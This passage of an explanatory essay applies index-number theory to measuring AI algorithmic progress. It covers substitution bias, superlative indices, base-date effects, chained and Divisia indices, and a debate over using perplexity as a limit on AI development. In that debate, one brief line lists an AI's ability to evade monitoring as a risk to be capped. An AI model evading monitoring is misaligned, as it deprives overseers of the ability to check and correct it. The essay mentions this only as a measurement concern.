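|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Old basket | 4.73 | 2.2 |
| Törnqvist | Average of old and new shares | 8.94 | 3.0 |
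| Fisher | Both baskets | 9.14 | 3.0 |
| Paasche | New basket | 17.65 | 4.2 |

For consumer prices, the choice of weights matters far more than the type of mean. Kurtzon (2017), in *How Much Does Formula vs. Chaining Matter for a Cost-of-Living Index?*, compared two official American price indices over the ten years to December 2009. One held quantities fixed for about three years on average, and the other used the Törnqvist formula with new spending shares every month. Replacing the fixed quantities with actual shares explained about 86% of the gap between the two indices, while switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean explained about 2%.

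That result depends on prices changing very little within a month. In our example, unit compute costs fall by factors of 4 to 25 in a single comparison, and the type of mean matters much more. Going from Laspeyres to Törnqvist changes both the mean and the shares. The change of mean accounts for 21% of the logarithmic gap if we make it first, and 47% if we make it second. The choice of formula can therefore matter when the dates compared are far apart.

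The formulas also react differently to measurement error. If the true multiplier for agentic work were 50 instead of 25, Laspeyres would rise only from 4.73 to 4.75, while Törnqvist would rise to 10.6, Fisher to 11.7 and Paasche to 28.9. Software work has some of the weakest data of any skill, so a figure that gives it a large weight needs a wider range.

### Substitution bias

The Laspeyres and Paasche formulas each describe a particular basket of skills. Users may instead want to know how much less compute they need to be equally well served, whatever mix of skills achieves that. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) calls an index for a particular basket a *cost-of-goods index* and an index for being equally well served a *cost-of-living index*.

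The Russian economist Alexander Konüs defined the second kind precisely in 1924. His *true cost index* compares the least that someone would have to spend at each date to reach the same level of satisfaction. For AI, the true multiplier is

M_true = least compute with the old methods / least compute with the new methods

with the same level of usefulness in both.

The earlier example with two skills shows how this differs from a fixed basket. At the old date, text prediction and software work each take 8 units of compute. At the new date, text prediction takes 4 units and software work takes 1. Suppose the usefulness of a basket is √(text × software). A user who measures usefulness this way always does best by splitting their compute equally between the two skills.

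At the old date, the user uses one unit of each skill and gets a usefulness of 1. The Laspeyres multiplier for that basket is 16/5 = 3.2, as before. At the new date, half a unit of text and two units of software give the same usefulness, because √(0.5 × 2) = 1, but require only 2 + 2 = 4 units of compute instead of 5. The true multiplier is therefore 16/4 = 4. Laspeyres is too low because it includes text that the user would have swapped for software.

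The new basket instead overstates the gain. With 16 units at the new date, the user gets two units of text and eight of software, which have a usefulness of 4. The old methods would have needed 80 units for that basket, so the Paasche multiplier is 80/16 = 5. But the user would have chosen less software at the old date, when it took more units to produce. Four units of each skill would have been equally useful and needed only 64 units, so the true multiplier is again 64/16 = 4.

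*Substitution bias* is the error from ignoring such swaps. The old basket understates the gain and the new basket overstates it. A multiplier is the inverse of a price change, so the signs are reversed in the price literature, where a Laspeyres index overstates inflation.

Konüs's argument does not depend on the square-root rule. Diewert (2021) explains in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* that the old basket is always one way to reach the old level of satisfaction, so the cheapest way to reach that level at the new date cannot cost more than that basket. The true multiplier for the old level is therefore at least as high as Laspeyres. By the same reasoning, the true multiplier for the new level is no higher than Paasche.

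These two statements are about different levels of satisfaction. A single true multiplier lies between Laspeyres and Paasche if people's preferences meet two conditions. First, they must be stable, so that people would make the same choices at both dates given the same costs and budget. Second, they must be *homothetic*, which means that someone with twice the budget would want twice as much of everything. Shares then depend on relative costs and not on total spending.

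Diewert acknowledges that evidence on consumers contradicts the second condition, which is doubtful for AI too. A programmer with ten times as much compute would probably not want ten times as many autocompleted lines of code, and might use most of the extra compute for agents. Konüs proved that if preferences are stable but not homothetic, the true multiplier still lies between the results of the two formulas for at least one level of satisfaction between the old and the new.

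### Reading the gap between Laspeyres and Paasche

Substitution bias disappears if people need skills in fixed proportions. Suppose the user in the two-skill example needs exactly one unit of text for every unit of software, perhaps because every program must come with a written explanation. Swapping one skill for the other then can't reduce the 5 units that the old basket takes at the new date. Software's share falls to 20%, so the Paasche multiplier is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, the same as the Laspeyres multiplier.

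In the three-skill example, fixed proportions would have cut the share of agentic work from 5% to just under 1%. If the shares had instead stayed at 80%, 15% and 5%, the Paasche multiplier would have been 6.85, already well above the Laspeyres figure of 4.73.

The actual shift in the example is far larger. If total spending on compute stays the same, text prediction gets a quarter of its former compute but needs only a quarter as much per unit, so users get as much text as before. They get 37 times as much reasoning and 225 times as much agentic work. The compute needed per unit of agentic work fell by a factor of 6.25 relative to text, while its use grew by a factor of 225. Stable preferences could explain this only if users were extremely willing to replace text prediction with agents. A change in preferences seems at least as likely.

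The bounds become unreliable when users' preferences change. With the earlier multipliers of 2 for text and 8 for software, for example, users might put 90% of their compute into software at the old date and 10% at the new one. At each date they would keep their current shares however much compute each skill required, so the shift in shares comes entirely from their changed preferences.

| Measure | Multiplier |
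|---|---|
| True multiplier for the old wants | 6.96 |
| Laspeyres | 6.15 |
| Fisher and Törnqvist | 4.00 |
| Paasche | 2.60 |
| True multiplier for the new wants | 2.30 |

The Laspeyres multiplier now exceeds the Paasche multiplier, and both true multipliers lie outside the range between them. With stable, homothetic preferences, Laspeyres can never exceed Paasche, so comparing the two is a partial check on the assumptions. If Laspeyres is larger, at least one assumption is false or the data are wrong.

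Passing the check proves much less. The three-skill example passes, since 4.73 is below 17.65, but two different explanations fit those figures. In the first, users' preferences have not changed, the true multiplier lies between the two figures, and the whole gap is substitution bias. In the second, users need skills in fixed proportions at each date, but the proportions have changed. There is then no substitution bias. The true multiplier is exactly 4.73 for users with the old preferences and exactly 17.65 for users with the new ones, and Fisher's 9.14 is wrong for both groups.

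We cannot determine which explanation is right from costs and shares at two dates. The same problem applies to the rise of programming on OpenRouter during 2025. Some customers may have switched to programming because it became cheaper. Others may have started because new tools appeared, or because models could do work that they could not do before at any price. A price cut on an unchanged model would provide better evidence. If customers' shares barely moved after such a cut, substitution could explain little of the long-run shift.

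When preferences have changed, Diewert recommends calculating the true index with the old preferences and again with the new ones, then taking the geometric mean. In the two-skill example this gives √(6.96 × 2.30) = 4, and the Törnqvist formula gives the same answer without any knowledge of the preferences. The two methods also agree more generally under certain assumptions about costs, if people's willingness to substitute one skill for another is the same at both dates. Diewert (2023), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, notes that this result does not cover every change in tastes. For the shift in consumer habits during the Covid pandemic, he suggests that statisticians would need to estimate preferences separately for the periods before and during the pandemic.

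This kind of average is a reasonable summary, but it combines two groups that want different things. Someone who plans to spend on agents in the coming year would learn more from the 17.65.

### Superlative indices

The true index depends on preferences that nobody can observe directly. One could try to estimate them statistically, but the number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of skills. In 1976 Diewert showed that some simple formulas give the right answer without this estimation.

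A formula is *exact* for a type of preference if it equals the true index whenever people have preferences of that type and choose the cheapest suitable basket. For example, Laspeyres and Paasche are both exact for fixed proportions. A formula is *superlative* if it is exact for a type of preference flexible enough to approximate any smooth, homothetic preferences near a given point. The approximation has to match both what people currently choose and how readily they substitute. Fisher and Törnqvist are superlative, but Laspeyres and Paasche are not.

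The proof for Fisher is short. Let K be the least compute that gives one unit of usefulness, and suppose that

K² = Σ_i Σ_j b_ij × c_i × c_j

where c_i is the unit compute cost of skill i, and the numbers b_ij describe the user's preferences, with b_ij = b_ji. Three skills require six such numbers. A standard result called Shephard's lemma links K to the user's choices: the amount of a skill in the cheapest basket equals the rate at which the basket's total cost rises as that skill's unit cost rises. Applying the lemma at both dates gives

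M_L = K(old)² / X and M_P = X / K(new)²

where X is the sum of b_ij × c_i(old) × c_j(new) over all pairs of skills. We do not know X, but it cancels when we multiply the two formulas. The product is K(old)² / K(new)², and its square root, the Fisher multiplier, is K(old) / K(new), which is the true multiplier.

The square-root rule from the two-skill example belongs to this family, with K² = 4 × c_1 × c_2. At the old date K² is 4 × 8 × 8 = 256, at the new date it is 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, and X is 80. Laspeyres is 256/80 = 3.2, Paasche is 80/16 = 5, and Fisher is √(256/16) = 4, as before. Fixed proportions also belong to the family, so Fisher is right in that case, while Törnqvist is slightly off, at 3.25 instead of 3.2.

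The Törnqvist formula is exact for a different family of cost functions, in which the logarithm of the least cost is a quadratic function of the logarithms of the unit costs. Its advantage is that it can also be used when preferences are not homothetic, in which case it gives the true multiplier for a level of satisfaction between the old and the new.

Superlative formulas nearly agree with one another when costs and quantities change little, but they may diverge over long periods or when progress is very uneven. Diewert warns that after large changes the data may fall outside the range in which the assumed preferences make sense, so the formulas are no longer exact. According to an early draft of the IMF manual's introduction, the formulas can differ significantly when prices and quantities fluctuate severely.

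In the three-skill example, Fisher and Törnqvist differ by only 2%, partly by luck. Suppose instead that one skill has a multiplier of 2 while its share falls from 99% to 40%, and another has a multiplier of 1,000 while its share rises from 1% to 60%. Laspeyres is then about 2, Paasche about 600, Fisher 35 and Törnqvist 13. Diewert and Shimizu note that Fisher is likely to be more sensitive to such outliers in detailed data. Some AI multipliers are in the thousands, including the estimate above 3,900 for instruction following, so it is worth calculating both formulas. If the results differ widely, neither is a very reliable estimate of the true index.

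The theorem also applies poorly to training compute. It uses Shephard's lemma to infer people's preferences from their spending shares, which works only if they face a separate cost for each skill and choose how much of each to buy. But training compute is a joint cost, so any shares that an analyst assigns to the skills reflect the analyst's method, and a superlative formula cannot recover preferences from them.

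The bounds can fail for the same reason. In an extreme case, a training run large enough for the most demanding skill also produces all the others with no extra compute. If text prediction and software work each need a run of 8 units at the old date, a single run of 8 units provides both. At the new date they need 4 units and 1 unit, so a run of 4 provides both. The developer now needs half as much compute, so the true multiplier is 2, which is lower than the Laspeyres figure of 3.2 for one unit of each skill. Progress on software beyond a factor of 2 doesn't reduce the developer's compute use further, because text prediction still requires a run of 4 units.

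The theorem applies better to inference. Customers pay for each request and can choose between spending their next dollar on a chatbot's answer or an agent's work, so their spending shares contain information about their preferences. The theorem still assumes that they choose sensibly among tasks that were available at both dates, and many agentic tasks were not.

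## How the base date and the reference algorithm change the result

US economists learned how much a base date matters when computers became cheap. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates US gross domestic product (GDP), used to value every year's output at the prices of one base year, so that growth in "real" GDP reflected changes in quantities and not inflation. But whenever the BEA moved the base year, from 1972 to 1982 and later to 1987, measured growth changed for every year in the series.

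An index of algorithmic progress has the same problem with its skill weights. Even the multiplier for a single skill depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference, a problem GDP does not have.

### Computers in American GDP

The effect appears even with only two goods. In the first year, a country produces 90 units of food and 10 units of computing, and every unit costs $1. In the second year, it produces the same amount of food at the same price, but 40 units of computing at 25 cents each. At first-year prices, output rises from $100 to $130, or 30%. At second-year prices, it rises from $92.50 to $100, or 8%.

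The American figures moved in the same direction, though by much less. According to *Alternative Measures of Real GNP*, computer prices fell by about 15% a year from 1982 to 1988. Gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, therefore grew about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly at 1987 prices than at 1982 prices. The choice of weights had already mattered in the 1970s because of swings in energy and food prices, but some of those swings later reversed.

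Landefeld and Parker explain in *Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* that the error from a fixed base usually has a predictable direction. Output tends to grow fastest for goods that are getting cheaper. A fixed base understates growth in the years before it, because prices from a later year give those goods too little weight, and overstates growth in the years after it. The exceptions are goods whose price and quantity rise together, such as government purchases during the military build-up for the Korean War.

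Revisions caused only by a new base year became an issue in public debates over budget projections and monetary policy. The old index also understated earlier post-war expansions and overstated the one then under way. Landefeld and Parker estimate that comparisons with the earlier expansions may have made the later one look stronger by roughly a full percentage point of growth.

In 1996 the BEA stopped using a single base year to calculate growth and began chaining yearly comparisons, each calculated with the Fisher formula. With this method, later price changes no longer lead to what Landefeld and Parker call the "rewriting of economic history". The old index, for example, exaggerated the fall in US GDP at the end of the Second World War. The country sharply cut its production of military equipment, and the index valued that equipment at the prices of a much later year, when it was relatively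 expensive.

A drawback of chaining is that the parts of GDP no longer add up to the total. Many users wanted figures in dollars, so the BEA applied the chained growth rates to the dollar values of 1992. In these "chained (1992) dollars", business equipment accounts for 6.2% of growth in the expansion of 1954 to 1957, and 8.4% of the growth is not assigned to any category. With a base in the middle of that expansion, equipment accounts for 10.1% and the unassigned part almost disappears. Anyone measuring each skill's contribution to a chained index of algorithmic progress would have the same difficulty.

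The three-skill example with multipliers of 4, 16 and 25 can be recalculated in the same way as GDP. The value of what users get grows by a factor of 17.65 at the starting unit compute costs and by a factor of 4.73 at the final ones. These factors equal the Paasche and Laspeyres multipliers, respectively. Because total spending is the same at both dates, valuing output at the old costs gives the same factor as using the new basket, and vice versa.

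### Do recent prices hide revolutions?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, goes further and concludes from this arithmetic that real GDP mostly measures growth in the industries that technology has changed least. When statisticians value the past at recent prices, housing and other things that are expensive today dominate the total, while goods that have become very cheap count for almost nothing, even if they were once precious. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although no amount of money could have bought a smartphone then. If he is right, GDP could rise smoothly through an enormous change in AI, and smooth growth would be no evidence that AI was advancing gradually.

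Critics reply that cheap goods deserve their small weight. In 1960 the few existing computers did valuable work for banks and the space programme, while much of today's computing goes into games and short videos. A price reflects what one more unit is worth to the buyer. Over a short period, the gain to consumers is therefore approximately

gain ≈ p_1 × Δq_1 + p_2 × Δq_2 + ...

where p is the price of each good and Δq is the change in the quantity people consume. A fall in cost says little about value by itself. Keeping a spacecraft on Mars could become a billion times cheaper without making most people noticeably better off.

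Wentworth accepts that prices are informative about small changes, but over decades they leave out the extra value of the first units. The first few thousand smartphones would have been worth far more to their buyers than the latest few thousand, and today's price applies only to the latest ones. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since Wentworth wants to know whether a GDP curve would show a technological revolution, and the critics want to know how much better off people are.

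Wentworth's argument applies fully only to an index with fixed recent prices, which the US stopped using in 1996. Even then, a good disappears from the index only if its price falls by more than its use grows. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper and people use ten times as much, spending on it falls to a tenth. In the three-skill example, agentic work becomes 25 times cheaper but its use grows 225-fold, so it accounts for 57% of all growth even at end-date costs. Programming's rising share of traffic on OpenRouter suggests that software work has behaved more like agentic work in this example. Wentworth's conclusion is probably right for a skill that nearly everyone already has enough of, such as spelling correction.

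### Algorithms that improve at different rates with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, revised 2026) covers only text prediction, so the weights of different skills don't affect its results. It compares two designs for language models, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. The LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward, was a leading design until the Transformer appeared in 2017.

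They trained both designs at many sizes on the same collection of web text, tuning each design's learning rate separately. They also trained a "retro" Transformer, in which they replaced four modern components with older equivalents. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

to the best results at each level of compute. L is the prediction error and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows.

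| Design | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

Ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable error of an LSTM by 14% and that of a modern Transformer by 19%. This small difference adds up over many powers of ten. To find the multiplier, we set the two errors equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM needs:

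C_LSTM / C_Transformer = k × C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = k × C_Transformer^0.39

where k is a constant. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the multiplier would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold.

In the experiments, the multiplier rose from 7.9 at an avoidable error threshold of 3.4 to 29 at a threshold of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The modern and retro Transformers, by contrast, have almost the same exponent, so the gain from the newer components barely depends on scale.

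When Gundlach and colleagues tested four components separately, the individual gains multiplied to 3.55, but changing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run much worse than it did in the original. A component can look more important than it was because the rest of the modern recipe depends on it. Because of this effect of the reference algorithm, an analyst who multiplies separately measured gains can overstate the total.

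The paper identifies one other improvement that matters more at larger scale, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. A 2020 rule, named after its lead author, Jared Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into model size. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule divides it about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are almost equally good at modest scale, but that the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, which they take to be 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

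At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers under the Kaplan rule gives a multiplier of 352. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for other improvements gives a total gain of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been only a factor of 20.

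### The same models at 63% a year and at zero

The choice of reference can decide whether there seems to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern *mixture-of-experts* Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. These models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, while an ordinary "dense" Transformer activates all of them.

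The multiplier of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers. The training method never changes in this example, so the 63% comes entirely from larger budgets, which increase the LSTM's disadvantage. Notable models' training compute has grown by about 4.1 times a year. With the rounded exponents in the table, this implies annual growth of 59% for the retro Transformer and 73% for the modern one, and the paper's figure lies between the two.

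The zero for progress against dense Transformers is less certain than the 63%, because it assumes that a mixture of experts is always twice as efficient as a dense model. Forethought cites two later papers that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. In both papers, the gain kept growing with scale. If they are right, the series would show some progress against dense Transformers too. The general argument would still hold for any improvement whose gain does not depend on scale.

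### When the Transformer gets its credit

Figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest how far results from a fixed reference and from year-by-year measurement would differ, although the paper does not make this comparison. Measuring each year's methods against the previous year's counts the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer once, in the year of the switch. At 2017 compute levels, that gain is a multiplier of about 77. Later comparisons are between Transformers, so the switch adds nothing more.

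An analyst who keeps the LSTM as the reference until 2023 measures the same switch at 2023 compute levels and gets about 352. The two figures may refer to slightly different versions of the Transformer, but these versions differ much less from each other than from the LSTM.

If compute was 4.1 times lower in 2022 than in 2023, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 2.5 from the Chinchilla rule in the year developers learned of it.

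| Improvement | Measured when introduced | Measured at 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 77 | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Both | about 190 | about 1,300 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 7, although they cover the same two inventions. This factor comes from better methods and larger budgets acting together. With a fixed LSTM reference, it is included in algorithmic progress, while in the yearly comparison it is included in the gains from spending more on compute.

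Both treatments are defensible. A developer in 2023 who had to go back to LSTMs would have needed about 352 times as much compute, while someone judging the new design's worth in 2017 would have needed the factor of 77. The geometric mean of the two, which is how Fisher's formula combines old and new baskets, is about 165, but it describes neither situation.

Forethought reports a comparison that separates the two causes more directly. It comes from an earlier version of the paper, whose estimates differ somewhat. From 2017 to 2025, the multiplier grew by a factor of 21,400 if compute rose as it did historically, but only by a factor of 155 if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time was about 7 months in the first case and 13 months in the second. Most of the factor of 155 came from the switch to Transformers, so a constant-compute index starting just after the switch would show much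 slower progress.

All of these large multipliers are extrapolations. The biggest Transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about 65,000 times less than the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Starting from the measured error at 10^16 FLOP, they got total multipliers for 2023 ranging from 485 to 35,860, compared with their main estimate of 3,360. LSTMs have also received much less tuning at large scale than Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The evidence that the multiplier grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for the specific estimate of 352.

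### Choosing a reference for forecasts

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers who report a trend in efficiency should state a fixed reference algorithm. Otherwise, one team could report a gain of 63% a year and another no gain for the same models, and readers could not reconcile the two figures. Gundlach and colleagues also warn forecasters that progress relative to an old algorithm can continue indefinitely without any improvement on current methods.

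Naming the reference algorithm makes a figure reproducible, but which algorithm to choose depends on how the figure will be used. For a history of the field, an old algorithm is reasonable if it can reach the performance threshold. If it can't, the multiplier is infinite. Forecasters have more reason to start from current methods.

AI Futures (2025), a group that forecasts AI progress, takes this approach in its AI Futures Model. It defines effective compute as the training compute developers would need to match the best systems of a given date with today's training process. If the best system of 2030 took 10^28 FLOP to train and today's process would need 10^30 FLOP to match it, effective compute in 2030 would be 10^30 FLOP.

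The model then relates effective compute to the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. AI Futures extrapolates this relationship to estimate how much effective compute would be enough to automate all of an AI company's coding.

"Today's training process" is a base date that moves whenever the forecasters update their definition. If the old and new processes differ only by a constant factor, the update divides every past and future value by the same number and leaves growth rates unchanged. Different exponents change the growth rates too. For example, with the exponents from the LSTM experiments, a tenfold rise in effective compute measured with modern Transformers is a 24-fold rise measured with LSTMs.

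Davidson has described a more extreme case, in which a new paradigm makes each doubling of compute as valuable as a thousandfold increase is today. Ten times as much compute is a little over three doublings, so a tenfold efficiency gain measured within the new paradigm would be a gain of about 10 billion times measured within the old one. Two people describing the same systems could therefore report either modest algorithmic progress or more than a decade's worth at recent rates, depending on which paradigm they used as the reference.

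Such differences can change forecasts substantially. Davidson's earlier forecasting model, with his original settings, gave 2040 as the arrival date for artificial general intelligence. According to AI Futures, the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, because both compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. A forecaster who applies a growth rate measured against one reference to effective compute defined by another could make a similarly important error without changing any data.

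### Perplexity as a fixed basket of one skill

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed using a fixed measure to set limits on AI development. Pachocki's essay arguing for perplexity as a shared measure suggests that developers adopt common limits based on it and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

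The proposed scale is *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, on code that OpenAI keeps out of its training data, and lower values are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

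In index theory, this is a fixed basket with all its weight on one skill. That suits a limit, because a loss of 0.70 on an unchanged test means the same thing every year, whereas a model could cross a limit on a chained index merely because someone updated the weights. Perplexity also improves when developers use compute more efficiently, which a cap on compute would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member making this point and considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

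The projected time until a model reaches a limit depends heavily on the period used for the extrapolation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after the main stage of training, but objected to using it as a limit. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the results.

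| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index because of its later training. GPT-4.5 and o3 are stronger evidence against the proposal, because GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower even though its advantage in loss equals more than a year of progress at the 2022 to 2025 pace. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. The capability index has its own weights, so it isn't neutral, but no plausible weighting would give GPT-4o and o1 equal scores for reasoning.

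Companies would also use different baskets. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so according to Kaplan one can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels. A shared limit of 0.70 would therefore not mean the same thing at each company unless they agreed on a test. Developers could also shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that developers who could no longer improve text prediction under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". In a price index, substitution gradually makes a fixed basket less representative. Here the limit itself would cause the substitution by pushing developers toward the skills that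 the basket leaves out.

Pachocki's limits would also draw on other measurements, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining these into one limit would require the companies to agree on weights. Separate limits would avoid that negotiation and prevent a high score on one measure from hiding a dangerous score on another.

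## Chaining yearly comparisons with the Divisia and Törnqvist indices

A chained index uses a new base date each year. To build one, we choose a two-date formula, such as Laspeyres or Törnqvist, and calculate each skill's multiplier for the first year, which is the factor by which the compute it needs falls from the start of the year to the end. We put these multipliers and the first year's shares into the formula, then repeat the calculation for each later year with that year's multipliers and shares. Each yearly result is a *link*, and the product of the links is the chained multiplier.

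### The three-skill example in two steps

In the running example, the yearly multipliers are 2 for text prediction, 4 for reasoning and 5 for agentic work. Their shares, in the same order, are 80%, 15% and 5% at the start, 50%, 35% and 15% after one year, and 20%, 35% and 45% after two years. A chained index can use the shares after one year twice, as the new weights for year 1 and the old weights for year 2.

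With old weights, the Laspeyres links are

year 1: 1 / (0.80/2 + 0.15/4 + 0.05/5) = 2.23

year 2: 1 / (0.50/2 + 0.35/4 + 0.15/5) = 2.72

and their product is 6.08. With new weights, the Paasche links are

year 1: 0.50 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15

year 2: 0.20 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.05

and their product is 12.76.

| Formula | Year 1 | Year 2 | Chained | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 2.23 | 2.72 | 6.08 | 4.73 |
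| Törnqvist | 2.61 | 3.36 | 8.75 | 8.94 |
| Fisher | 2.65 | 3.32 | 8.81 | 9.14 |
| Paasche | 3.15 | 4.05 | 12.76 | 17.65 |

The direct Paasche multiplier is 3.7 times the direct Laspeyres multiplier. Chaining reduces this ratio to 2.1 because it updates the weights each year, whereas the direct Laspeyres index keeps the old basket. Text prediction improves more slowly than the other skills, so after a year it takes up 89% of the compute for that basket. The direct Laspeyres index therefore gives text a weight of 89% in year 2, although users by then spend only 50% of their compute on it. Using the actual shares raises the result for year 2 from 2.12 to 2.72.

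The direct Paasche index has the opposite fault. After one year, agentic work would take up 56% of the compute for the final basket, but its actual share is 15%. Using the actual shares lowers the result for year 1 from 4.36 to 3.15.

Chaining helps here because costs and shares keep moving in the same direction, so each link covers a smaller change than the direct comparison. Halving the length of each link doubles the number of links but cuts the gap within each one to roughly a quarter on a logarithmic scale, so the total gap roughly halves. If the shares changed evenly within each year, monthly links would reduce the factor of 2.1 to about 1.07. Diewert found the same narrowing in Canadian consumption data for 1947 to 1971. If costs and shares swing back and forth, chaining can introduce new errors.

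A narrow gap makes the choice of formula less important, but the middle figure may still not measure what the reader wants to know. In *Price and Productivity Measurement*, Diewert, Balk and colleagues (2010) ask whether chained indices are really closer to the truth, as their reputation suggests, and note that statistical agencies adopted them without convincing theoretical proof that they are.

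The choice of formula still matters a good deal with yearly links. The European Union's main consumer price index is a chained Laspeyres index, while one of the official American indices is a chained Törnqvist (Oulton, 2007, *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*). In the three-skill example, the chained Laspeyres index gives 6.08 and the chained Törnqvist gives 8.75.

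### From yearly links to a continuous index

If costs and shares change smoothly, all four formulas approach the same figure as the links get shorter. That limit is the *Divisia index*, which the French economist François Divisia derived in the 1920s. The English economist T. L. Bennet had published almost the same derivation in 1920.

The derivation starts from total spending on compute, V, which is the sum of each skill's unit compute cost c_i times the amount q_i that people use. Over a very short time, the proportional change in V splits into two parts:

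d ln V = Σ s_i d ln c_i + Σ s_i d ln q_i

Here d ln means a tiny proportional change, and s_i is the skill's share of spending at that moment. If a skill takes up 10% of spending and its unit cost falls by 1%, total spending falls by 0.1%. The first sum contains every such effect of changing costs, and the second contains the effects of changing use. Divisia took the first sum as the change in the price index. Since a multiplier rises as the cost falls, the sign reverses:

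d ln M = Σ s_i(t) d ln m_i

To get the multiplier for a whole period from 0 to T, we add up these small changes:

ln M = ∫ Σ s_i(t) (d ln m_i / dt) dt

At the start of the running example, the growth rate is 0.80 × ln 2 + 0.15 × ln 4 + 0.05 × ln 5 = 0.84, or a factor of 2.3 a year. With the final shares, it is 1.35, or a factor of 3.9 a year. Each skill improves at a constant rate, so the index accelerates only because users move toward the skills that improve fastest.

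Nobody measures shares continuously, so we have to approximate the Divisia index. The Törnqvist index replaces the changing share s_i(t) in each interval with the average of its first and last values. This gives exactly the Divisia multiplier if each skill improves at a constant rate and its share changes linearly between the two dates. If that holds within each year of the example, the Divisia multiplier is the chained Törnqvist figure, 8.75. The direct Törnqvist figure, 8.94, is slightly too high because a straight line over both years puts agentic work's share at 25% after the first year, when it was actually 15%.

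The Laspeyres and Paasche indices also approximate the Divisia index, Laspeyres with the shares at the start of each interval and Paasche with the shares at the end. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, points out that the continuous formula gives no economic reason to prefer any one of these approximations over the others. The argument for Törnqvist comes from Diewert's work on superlative indices.

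Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, regards the Divisia index as the ideal and judges practical formulas by how closely they approach it. He compares this to the way physicists calculate the flow of heat as if matter were continuous, although they know it consists of atoms. One advantage of the Divisia index is that it can be calculated in stages. Combining reasoning with agentic work and then adding text prediction gives the same result as combining all three at once. The Törnqvist index only comes close, giving 2.604 in two stages and 2.607 in one for year 1 of the example.

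The comparison with heat works less well for AI, because progress often comes in large jumps. A single new training method can cut the compute needed for a skill tenfold, and that skill's share may jump at about the same time. The result of the Divisia formula then depends on which change came first.

### Why the order of events matters

Suppose reasoning comes to need 100 times less compute while text prediction does not improve, and reasoning's share of spending rises from 10% to 90%. If the gain comes while the share is still 10%, the Divisia index rises by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.6. If the gain comes after the share has reached 90%, the index rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63. Both cases start with the same compute requirements and spending shares, and both end with the same ones.

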